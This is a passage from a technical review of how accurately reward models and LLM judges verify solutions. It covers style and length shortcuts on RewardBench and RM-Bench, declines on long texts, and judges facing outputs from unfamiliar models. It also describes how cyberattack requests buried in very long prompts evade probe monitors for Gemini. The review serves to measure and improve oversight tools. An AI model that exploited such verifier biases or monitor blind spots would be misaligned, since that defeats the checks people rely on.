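The "triangle" rule shows that the test set contains a shortcut, but not that GPT-4.1, Gemini or any other judge uses it. A language model that has never seen the corpus's labels can't have learned from them that "---" is associated with correct proofs, although it might favor tidy formatting for other reasons.

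A verifier trained on the corpus, by contrast, could learn which topics and authors tend to be wrong. One such model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 83.8% on the test proofs, level with OpenAI's o4-mini. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size without that training, scored 70.7%. Some of the 13-point difference may come from learning those patterns and some from real skill at checking proofs, but we can't tell how much comes from each using accuracy alone.

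To tell whether a verifier is judging the content or a surface feature, one has to change the feature, leave the content alone, and see whether the verdict changes. For the corpus, that could mean deleting the hyphens from every proof and judging the proofs again, but Mahdavi and colleagues do not report such a test. *reWordBench* (2025) systematically alters the inputs to reward models in ways that preserve the meaning, or at least the correct ranking, and finds that state-of-the-art models perform substantially worse. The older *RewardBench* is a useful example because later work changed its texts one at a time.

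### Short correct solutions and long incorrect ones

The mathematics part of *RewardBench* pairs a correct human solution with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. One problem asks for the smallest positive integer k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution factors 240 and reaches the answer, 900, in two steps. The GPT-4 solution starts by stating its goal and the reason for it, takes eight steps, and ends at 225. A verifier can use these differences in length and style to tell which solution a person wrote, and so choose the correct one without checking the mathematics.

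*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that human solutions in this set average 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407. A verifier might therefore score well without checking the content, by picking the shorter solution or the one that sounds less like a language model.

Kim and colleagues published RewardMATH in 2024 to try to fix this mismatch. GPT-4 rewrote each human solution in the step-by-step style of machine-generated ones, and the verifier had to score the rewritten solution above nine incorrect ones from various models. *AceMath* reports that most reward models fell from above 95% on the old pairs to around 30% or lower on RewardMATH.

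Rankings also changed. In the 2024 study, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, a small reward model that ranked near the top on the old pairs, fell below the model that had ranked last. Most LLM judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero for a different reason. They graded each solution separately and often gave all ten the same grade, and a tie counts as a failure.

### How much of the fall comes from the harder format

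Part of the fall occurs because winning nine comparisons is harder than winning one. If the comparisons were independent, a verifier that wins 95% of them would win all nine on only 63% of the problems ($0.95^9$), a drop of 32 points with no change in the verifier's ability.

The comparisons aren't independent, but the score has a lower limit even without that assumption. A verifier that loses 5% of its comparisons loses an average of 0.45 out of nine per problem. Even if each loss falls on a different problem, it fails at most 45% of the problems, so its score can't be lower than 55%. A verifier that scores 30% must have lost at least 7.8% of its comparisons. So the format alone can't lower a score from 95% to 30%, and the new solutions must also have made the individual comparisons harder.

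### Swapping one solution at a time

The 2024 study also mixed solutions from the two benchmarks. The 2025 follow-up by Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o for the rewriting and gives scores for 14 verifiers. The table shows five of them. In the first four columns, each correct solution is compared with one incorrect solution, so guessing yields 50%. In the last column, it is compared with nine, so guessing yields 10%.

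| Verifier | Human vs. GPT-4 (the old pairs) | Rewritten vs. GPT-4 | Human vs. various models | Rewritten vs. various models | Rewritten vs. nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 98.1% | 66.4% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1% | 20.2% | 79.5% | 50.6% | 7.0% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9% | 98.4% | 27.3% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
| internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 75.1% | 37.3% |
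| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 65.2% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 59.4% |

Skywork's score fell from 97.8% to 68.9% when both solutions changed and the format stayed the same, then to 20.1% with nine opponents. The second fall is larger in points, but guessing also scores much lower there. As a share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, Skywork went from 96% to 38% to 11%, so most of the loss came from changing the solutions. Its errors also cluster, since nine independent comparisons at 68.9% each would give 3.5% rather than 20.1%.

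Comparing the columns also shows whether a verifier uses an available shortcut. Every verifier was given the same short human solutions. When GPT-4o rewrote them and nothing else changed, Oasst's score dropped from 95.1% to 20.2%, far below guessing, so it had been rewarding something about the human wording. Kim and colleagues infer a bias towards short texts, which is plausible, although rewriting changes the style as well as the length.

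The rewriting didn't change Skywork's score, which fell by 30 points only when the incorrect solutions came from other models, so Skywork had been relying on something in the GPT-4 text. GRM-Gemma-2B had the opposite preference to Oasst, and rewriting raised its score from 66.9% to 98.4%, but it does slightly worse than guessing when both solutions are in ordinary machine style.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, rose from 66.4% on the old pairs to 88.5% when only the incorrect solutions changed. Subtler mistakes in the new solutions would explain Skywork's fall without any shortcut, but not this rise. The old pairs thus gave some verifiers scores that were too high and at least one a score that was much too low. A developer who used the old pairs to choose between Oasst and the Qwen model would have chosen the wrong one by a margin of 29 points.

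### Agreement with what happens in use

A better benchmark should more accurately predict how a verifier performs on a real policy's responses. In 2024 Kim and colleagues reported that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of policies optimized with each verifier, while scores on the old pairs showed almost no correlation. The follow-up shows which changes mattered.

For each verifier, the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 1,024 responses and measured how far the verifier's scores exceeded true accuracy as the number of candidates grew. They then measured how well each test design predicted this gap, using $r^2$, the share of the variation in the gap across verifiers that the benchmark score accounts for. With a Mistral-based policy and correct final answers as the standard, the old pairs gave an $r^2$ of 0.03. Rewriting only the correct solutions raised it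 to 0.18, replacing only the incorrect ones raised it to 0.25, and doing both raised it to 0.82. Adding the nine opponents raised it to 0.94.

Repairing only one solution in each pair therefore barely helped, probably because the two solutions still differed in style. Matching the texts helped far more than using the harder format. The evidence is narrow, though. It covers only 14 verifiers, school mathematics and small policies, and the benchmark used the same problems the policy was solving.

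*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports that, across eight open language models acting as judges, RewardMATH scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the models' own scores on mathematics problems. This would be expected if RewardMATH rewards understanding the solutions, but it is weaker evidence than the swaps because larger and newer models tend to be better at everything.

### Crossing correctness with style

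Rewriting a human solution changes its length, wording and level of detail at the same time. A cleaner approach is to compare responses with every combination of correctness and style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,327 prompts across chat, safety, mathematics and code.

For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so a verifier can't use authorship to tell them apart. In the safety part, an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful responses. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled responses repeatedly and used an answer key or test cases to identify the incorrect ones. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct response, and people checked the result. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type.

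Three correct and three incorrect versions of the response give nine comparisons per prompt. In three of them, both responses have the same style, and accuracy on these is called normal accuracy. In another three, the correct response has the more elaborate style, which is the easy case. In the last three, the incorrect response is more elaborate, which is the hard case. A verifier that ignored style would score the same in all three cases.

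Correct and incorrect responses in the same style have similar lengths. In mathematics, concise responses average 319 tokens when correct and 321 when incorrect, and Markdown responses average 720 in both cases. The relative difference between styles is largest in safety, where correct responses grow from 25 tokens to 385, followed by chat, where they grow from 40 to 423.

| Verifier | Easy | Normal | Hard |
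|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the highest average score of the nearly 40 verifiers tested, but it did worse than guessing in the hard case and was right in only 28.4% of hard mathematics comparisons. Thirteen of the top 20 verifiers also did worse than guessing in the hard case. SOLAR is an exception, with a mild preference for plainer responses.

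These figures are evidence that Skywork uses style, since only the style differs between the three columns. It also uses content, since otherwise its normal accuracy would be 50% rather than 74.7%. If the differences between its scores follow a bell curve, a more elaborate style affected them about as much as correctness did. The normal accuracy implies an effect of about 0.67 standard deviations for correctness, and the easy and hard accuracies imply about 0.66 for style.

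In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised the score to 4.66.

I would expect some critics to object that style and content are not fully separate here, and they'd have a point.

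A summary of a mathematical solution leaves out steps, and a verifier may reasonably score a solution lower when steps are missing. Some of the gap between easy and hard may therefore be due to missing content. The design also doesn't fully separate length from formatting, because removing the Markdown from mathematics responses shortened them from 720 tokens to about 500. And it covers only the cues its builders thought of. Liu and colleagues mention a verifier that strongly preferred code without explanation, which none of the three styles would reveal.

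The exact scores seem to depend on details of how the benchmark is built. The 2025 follow-up by Kim and colleagues rebuilt the mathematics part using the same method, and four verifiers that appear in both studies scored 7 to 13 points higher. Internlm2-7b-reward, for instance, rose from 71.4% to 78.3%. The best of the 14 verifiers reached 79.3%. In the rebuilt set, the concise incorrect solutions were not much shorter than the detailed ones, which weakens the contrast and may explain part of the rise.

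Liu and colleagues also compared benchmark scores with the performance of policies trained on four of the verifiers. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for *RewardBench*. Those p-values are consistent with twelve data points, which would be four verifiers on three kinds of task. With so few points, the 95% intervals are wide (about −0.03 to 0.85 and −0.41 to 0.70), so the data can't establish that one benchmark predicts policy performance better than the other.

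The follow-up's larger comparison is less favourable to style variations. It tested the same rewritten correct solutions against two sets of three incorrect ones. The $r^2$ with the best-of-N gap was 0.21 when the three were restylings of a single GPT-4o solution and 0.92 when they came from different models. Restyling one solution three times is a good test of whether a verifier reacts to style, but all three versions contain the same mistake, and a verifier in use has to catch many different ones.

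## Does verification become less accurate as the text gets longer?

Measured accuracy often, but not always, falls as texts get longer. In most studies, the longer texts also differ in other ways that make them harder to judge. The effect of length depends on whether the long text is the response, the context it must agree with, or the verifier's own reasoning.

### Long responses

DeltaBench (He et al., February 2025) contains 1,236 reasoning traces that average 4,418 tokens. Three early reasoning models generated the traces. Just under half are about mathematics, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 divided each trace into an average of 16 sections, and people with master's or doctoral degrees marked the faulty ones. The verifiers then had to find every faulty section.

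The best LLM judge, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 of only 40.8% (37% precision, 57% recall), and the best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 of only 29.2%. The LLM judges did best on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. The process reward models scored lower overall, but their F1 changed little with length.

He et al. attribute this stability to the way process reward models work, scoring one section after another instead of processing the whole trace at once. That may be right, but the models may also have found too few errors in short traces to get much worse on long ones. The six process reward models in the study had a mean F1 of 14%, and four of them scored about 12% or less.

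F1 can also fall with length even when the verifier's judgement stays the same. Suppose a verifier marks every section as faulty. If one section in five is faulty, its precision is 20%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 33%. If one section in twenty is faulty, its F1 is 10%. So if long traces contain a smaller share of faulty sections than short ones, that difference accounts for some of the decline in F1.

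Some failures came from ignoring instructions rather than from poor judgement. Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often solved the problem themselves instead of criticizing the trace. He and colleagues also used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors, so the collection gives little information about sound traces. This makes it hard to study wrongful rejections of sound steps, which should accumulate with length.

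### Two different scores called F1

*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an F1 of 73.5% on ProcessBench, the step-level collection of Zheng and colleagues. On DeltaBench, the model scores 29.2%. The two scores measure different things, so the 44-point difference can't simply be attributed to DeltaBench's longer traces.

On ProcessBench, the verifier has to identify only the earliest faulty step, and F1 combines two accuracies. On DeltaBench, it has to find all the faulty sections, and F1 combines precision and recall for each trace before averaging over traces. The choice of measure greatly affects the score. GPT-4-turbo has an F1 of 41% on DeltaBench, but it identified the first error in 57% of the traces and at least one error in 69%.

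The thresholds also differ, since He and colleagues set theirs from the scores on DeltaBench itself instead of taking one from ProcessBench. They thought their alternative rule, marking the lowest 5% of scores as faulty, overstated performance because it forces every verifier to mark a fixed proportion.

Ranking the sections by score avoids having to choose a threshold. The section that the Qwen model scored lowest was faulty in 49% of the traces.

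### Newer judges and longer documents

The judges tested in DeltaBench are now old. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) tested newer ones on six sets of expert-labelled outputs, which average 9,250 tokens. It divided each set into four equal groups, from shortest to longest, and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 in each group.

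| Outputs | Mean length in tokens | Accuracy as outputs get longer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | Falls |
| Research reports, plain text | 18,013 | Highest in the second-shortest group |
| Research reports, original layout | 10,131 | Falls |
| Medical reviews | 4,764 | No clear pattern |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | No fall; rises for some judges |
| Reasoning with a final answer | 3,053 | Falls |

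In three of the six sets, accuracy generally fell as the text got longer. Length is also a poor guide to which sets are difficult. The four judges averaged 69% when comparing the structure of surveys, the longest outputs, but only 58% when deciding whether a much shorter piece of reasoning had reached the right answer.

When Chen and colleagues added a reference answer to the prompt on the reasoning set, mean accuracy across all the judges they tested rose from 55% to 82%, although the responses were as long as before. This suggests that the judges could mostly find the final answer in the text and compare it with the reference, but had trouble working out for themselves whether it was right.

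The groups are small, so modest differences between them mean little. The reasoning set has 316 responses, or 79 per group, which gives a standard error of nearly 6 points. Chen and colleagues also count inputs that exceed a judge's limit as errors. This mostly affected prompts with added references or rubrics, which they left out of the length comparison.

A long response can mislead a judge by seeming thorough. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response had about 12,000 tokens, but only a few sentences dealt with the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

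### Judges that miss errors at every length

A judge can miss a faulty step because the trace is long or because the judge doesn't check the steps at all. Taşaltı and colleagues tested for the second cause in September 2026. They took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and used simple text edits to make four damaged copies of each. Three judges then decided whether the reasoning was sound.

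| Version of the solution | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6-35B | Accepted by R1-distill (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it occurs | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no detectable difference. The two larger judges rejected most solutions whose final answer no longer matched the reasoning, but they accepted more when the same wrong number appeared throughout, even though more of the text was wrong. They seem to check mainly whether the answer agrees with the reasoning.

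The judges missed changed middle numbers in short solutions as well as long ones. The solutions to the Portuguese school exams are much shorter than those to the competition problems, but on every set, the judges accepted solutions with a changed middle number at a rate within four points of their rate for unedited ones. Because they already missed these errors in the shortest solutions, their accuracy in catching them had little room to fall as length increased.

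The two larger judges were best at rejecting wrong final answers on the school exams. Either length or difficulty could explain this, because the exam problems are also much easier, and a judge that can solve a problem doesn't need to follow the reasoning. Taşaltı and colleagues also did not check by hand whether each changed number affected the later steps, so some of the edits may have been harmless slips that a lenient judge could reasonably overlook.

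### Long contexts

A judge may also have to check a short response against a long document. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave four LLM judges pairs of responses and asked which was better. One task used questions about a document, and the other used synthetic reasoning problems. For each task, they drew 150 pairs from each of seven ranges of context length, up to 128,000 tokens.

Below 1,000 tokens, most of the judges did well, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B was almost always right on the document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens. Model size didn't help much, since Qwen3-8B did about as well as the judges with 70 billion parameters on long contexts.

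These scores are too low to be explained by judges losing track of the document, because a judge that was guessing would be right about half the time. To score 0% on 150 pairs, a judge must either prefer the worse response or fail to give a usable verdict on every pair. Tang and colleagues found that judges often didn't follow the required output format when the input was long, and that their explanations sometimes contradicted their verdicts.

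We can estimate how much of a low score invalid output would have to explain. If a share $v$ of the outputs contains a usable verdict, and a share $q$ of those verdicts is right, the score is

$$s = vq$$

If usable verdicts are at least as accurate as guesses, their accuracy $q$ is at least 0.5, and the share of outputs with a usable verdict, $v$, is at most twice the score, $2s$. Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B scored 3% on the benchmark's document questions, so on this assumption at least 94% of its outputs contained no usable verdict. A score of 45% would require only 10% of outputs to be unusable. It could also occur with no unusable outputs if the judge was slightly less accurate than chance, or through sampling error, since the standard error on 150 pairs is 4 points.

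Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B scored between 49% and 60% on the benchmark's seven tasks when it had to choose the better of two responses, but 0% when it had to rank two responses, even though guessing would score 50% either way. Both tasks require the same judgement, so the form of the reply probably caused the difference. Invalid output can therefore explain the scores near zero, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much it contributes to those in the forties.

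### Training a judge for long contexts

Tang and colleagues tried to make a judge more accurate on long contexts by extending the length of input it can handle. They applied two standard methods to Con-J-Qwen2-7B, which has a limit of 32,000 tokens. One rescales the model's representation of token positions without further training, and the other fine-tunes the model on long texts. Both improved accuracy on long contexts but substantially lowered it on the short texts of *RewardBench*.

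Tang and colleagues generate long training examples from short ones, because even strong models judge very long inputs unreliably and would often label them wrongly. They first identify the passages of a long document that matter for the verdict and remove the rest. A strong model then judges the responses using this shortened document. Finally, the researchers put removed passages back until the document reaches the desired length, and keep the verdict as its label. The label is valid only if the removed passages were irrelevant to the verdict.

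They mixed these examples with ordinary short ones to preserve the judge's existing ability, and they report that accuracy on *RewardBench* held steady or improved. A second training stage favors explanations that agree with the verdict. On the seven pairwise tasks, Con-J-Qwen2-7B's mean score rose from 39% to 55% after the first stage and to 59% after the second.

About half of that 20-point gain only brought the judge up to chance, and could have come from learning the output format. On the whole benchmark, which includes rankings of up to four responses, the best trained judge scored 43.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9% and guessing would score 37.5%, so all of these judges are still far from accurate.

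### Probes on very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes classify the user's prompt, not the policy's response. Most were trained only on shorter prompts, including multi-turn conversations. The long test prompts contain a request among large amounts of code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

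| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum used at test time | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
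| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Every classifier in the table misses between 8% and 16% of short attacks, but miss rates on long attacks range from 0% to 99%. The attention probe misses 29 times as many long attacks as the rolling attention probe, though a developer who tested only on short attacks would consider it nearly as good.

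The two linear probes are both trained using the mean of their token scores and differ only in how they combine those scores at test time. The first still uses the mean, while the second computes a running average along the prompt and takes its highest value. This change reduces missed attacks from 99% to 2%, so the activations must have contained the necessary information, which the mean diluted. However, taking the maximum over so many tokens also causes false alarms.

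An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily in its average. The rolling version computes this average within each ten-token window and takes the highest result. A single suspicious token then has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens, and a short attack isn't averaged with a million tokens of code.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, largely because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory. The resulting probe had a weighted error of 2.38% over all the tests, compared with 2.64% for the rolling attention probe.

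Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and overlap.

Harder requests don't explain the length effect. The long attacks use different requests from the short ones, but the requests are similar in kind, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro missed slightly fewer of the long attacks. It's less clear that the result carries over to reasoning traces, because a harmful request is recognizable on its own, whereas an error in step 40 of a proof may be visible only when compared with step 5.

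### Long reasoning by the verifier

Some verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the length of this reasoning when R1-Distill-Qwen-14B judged solutions from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Correct verdicts usually came after fewer than 3,000 tokens of reasoning. The lengths for wrong verdicts were more evenly spread, with a sharp peak at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens.

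The peak probably consists largely of unfinished judgements, rather than wrong verdicts that the verifier reached through reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues found outputs in which the verifier repeated itself or kept trying new approaches until it reached the token limit. Such an output has no verdict, so it counts as wrong.

They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 verification examples that followed the required format, agreed with the human step labels and stayed below a maximum length. After this, its reasoning was mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long and its verdicts were much more accurate. Making the fine-tuned verifier continue and double-check its work improved its accuracy further. If length itself caused the errors, forcing the verifier to write more should have made it less accurate.

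Even recent judges can distort a benchmark by running out of tokens before they finish a verdict. Taşaltı and colleagues studied a score that credits a correct answer only if a judge also approves the reasoning. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, a judge from Google's Gemma 4 family ran out on 33% to 54% of its judgements of Qwen3.5 solutions to competition problems. A Qwen3.6 judge ran out on at most 18%, usually after writing its verdict. On solutions with long reasoning traces, requiring approval lowered the score by 5.7 points with the Gemma judge and 1.4 points with the Qwen judge. Unfinished verdicts could account for up to 93% of the 5.7-point drop.

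### Is length the cause?

Longer responses often come from harder problems and are more often wrong. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports that, on its chemistry problems, failed responses were consistently longer than successful ones across the ten best models. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) reports that 95% of the shortest responses to logic problems were correct, but fewer than 40% of the longest were. A judge without a reference answer has to work through those harder problems too, so it would probably make more mistakes on them even if the responses were short.

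A verifier's accuracy also depends on the share of responses that are correct, and how that share changes with length depends on the policy. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts responses to 500 mathematics problems into ten groups by length. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of correct responses fell from 93% in a middle group to 44% in the longest. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, it was 84% in the longest group, a few points below its peak.

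The accuracy of the earlier judge, which approves 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, would fall from 89% to 79% on DeepSeek-R1's responses and barely change on Qwen's. A developer could therefore measure a 10-point length effect with one policy and almost none with the other.

This can't explain the decline that Chen and colleagues found on surveys and research reports, where accuracy depends on comparing one output with another. That decline could have other causes, such as long reports being closer to each other in quality or covering more specialized topics.

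Some experiments on problem solving separate length from difficulty. In November 2026, *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* tested sixteen open models on chains of up to 128 simple inferences, with no distracting information. Most models could still follow the longest chains, although one 8-billion-parameter model fell to 70% accuracy. *Logical Phase Transitions* compares problems with similar numbers of premises but different logical complexity. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 78% to 50% as complexity rose. Both studies test problem solving, so they are only indirect evidence about verification, but they suggest that it is risky to treat length as a measure of difficulty.

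In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges evaluate the same answers twice, once alone and once with the reasoning trace that led to them. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, and on one set of factual questions only 23% were correct.

More text made one judge more lenient and another stricter. Qwen3-8B approved 50% of the incorrect answers without the trace and 86% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 29% without the trace and 8% with it, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. On grade-school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were correct, the trace raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75% to 95% because the judge approved almost everything, including more of the wrong answers.

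The main designs differ in what they hold fixed:

| Study | Held fixed as length changes | Also changes |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Type of verdict | Problem, subject, number and kind of errors |
| Chen and colleagues | Type of document and task | Topic, difficulty, differences in quality |
| Tang and colleagues | Type of task | Document, question, responses |
| Kramár and colleagues | Kind of request | Particular request, surrounding code |
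| Tu and colleagues | Question and answer | Information available to the judge |

Taşaltı and colleagues use paired edits that change correctness rather than length, while keeping the problem and nearly all of the text the same. These pairs can show whether a judge notices an error, but comparing the results across lengths still means comparing different problems.

Adding text without useful information comes closest to testing length alone. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into reasoning traces, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. But the process reward models in *CoLD* gave wordier steps higher scores. The inserted facts interrupted the argument, while the wordier steps kept its meaning, so even these two experiments change more than the number of tokens.

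## What happens when the outputs come from a model or style the verifier was not trained on?

Verifiers usually become less accurate when they judge responses from a model, or in a style, that was missing from their training data. The drop can be almost nothing or large enough to reduce accuracy to chance. Many published figures don't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, since the new responses may also be harder for any verifier to judge. The best way to separate the two is to keep the test set fixed and change only the training data.

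### Early experiments on prompts and responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model that compares English summaries and translated parts of its test data into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy was 72.3% on the original pairs, 70.3% when they translated only the prompts (the texts to be summarized), 65.7% when they translated only the responses, and 64.4% when they translated both.

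When the researchers replaced the prompts with random words, accuracy again fell less than they expected. The small effect of the prompts is therefore not necessarily a good sign. Nobody can check whether a summary is faithful without the text it summarizes, so the reward model was probably judging mostly how the summary reads. Machine translation can also make good and bad summaries harder to tell apart, which would lower any verifier's score.

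Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. An implicit reward model comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The implicit model scores a response by how much more likely the trained policy is to write it than the original policy. The implicit models did worse than the ordinary ones when only the prompts changed and when only the responses changed. Across the study's five shifted settings, which also include data from entirely different sources, their accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

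The ordinary reward models also lost accuracy on new sources. The table shows the accuracy of one, based on Gemma-2B, after training on each of three preference datasets.

| Training data | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 54.2% | 74.1% |

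The model trained on UltraFeedback loses 20 points when the test changes to HH-RLHF, partly because HH-RLHF is a harder test. Even the model trained on HH-RLHF scores only 70.4% on it. When models are compared on the same test, training on UltraFeedback instead of the test's own dataset lowers the score by 12 points on HH-RLHF and does not lower it on Chatbot Arena.

Even the 12-point difference may not come from the change in responses, because the standard for "better" changes too. People chose the better responses in HH-RLHF, while GPT-4 chose them in UltraFeedback. The good result on Chatbot Arena may also be partly due to the amount of data, since UltraFeedback has about 15 times as many pairs as HH-RLHF.

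### Judges trained on older models

Developers often train a judge on responses from current models and then use it on responses from later ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates this situation. (The hospital example comes from a different Singh.) The paper treats questions and responses as separate distributions, so that one can be changed while the other stays fixed.

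Nine models each wrote 20 responses to every question. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, four weak models got 17% to 26% of their responses right and five strong ones got 42% to 50%. The weak models are mostly older, such as Gemma-2-9B, and the strong ones newer, such as Gemma-3-12B. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, the same four weak models got 34% to 43% right and the same five strong ones got 56% to 69%.

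Each test item pairs a correct and an incorrect response from the same model, so a judge can't identify the correct one by recognizing which model wrote it. The weak and strong test sets use the same questions. A judge must pick the correct response in both orders to score on an item, so random guessing yields 25%.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges, using example verdicts from GPT-4o and three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the judge to imitate correct verdicts, DPO teaches it to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and the third method combines the two.

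Let $A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$ be the accuracy on strong models' responses of a judge trained on weak models' responses, and likewise for the other combinations. Singh and colleagues define four differences:

$$\text{FutureProof} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

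$$\text{BackCompatibility} = A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{CompatibilityShift} = A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})$$

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it judges responses from new models, and RefreshAdvantage is the gain from retraining the judge on those responses. BackCompatibility is the change in accuracy on old models' responses when the new judge replaces the old one. CompatibilityShift compares the new judge's accuracy on old and new responses.

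The next table gives the range and mean of each difference in percentage points, calculated from the paper's raw scores on questions that were not in the training data. It covers nine judges on DeepScaleR and six on MMLU-Pro, where the paper gives no scores for Llama.

| Difference | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9, mean −3.6 | −1.8 to −0.1, mean −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | +0.3 to +7.6, mean +4.1 | +1.3 to +4.4, mean +2.7 |
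| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to +2.1, mean −1.1 | −0.2 to +1.4, mean +0.7 |
| CompatibilityShift | −3.4 to +1.9, mean −1.6 | −2.0 to −0.4, mean −1.0 |

Retraining with the combined method produced the largest gain, 7.6 points, raising Ministral-8B's accuracy from 53.3% to 60.9%. The paper's text attributes this gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but its table shows a gain of 4.4 points for that judge. Gains on DeepScaleR were 4 points or more with DPO or the combined method, and at most 2 points with supervised fine-tuning alone. Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, and the smallest gains could be due to chance.

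### A harder test or a worse match?

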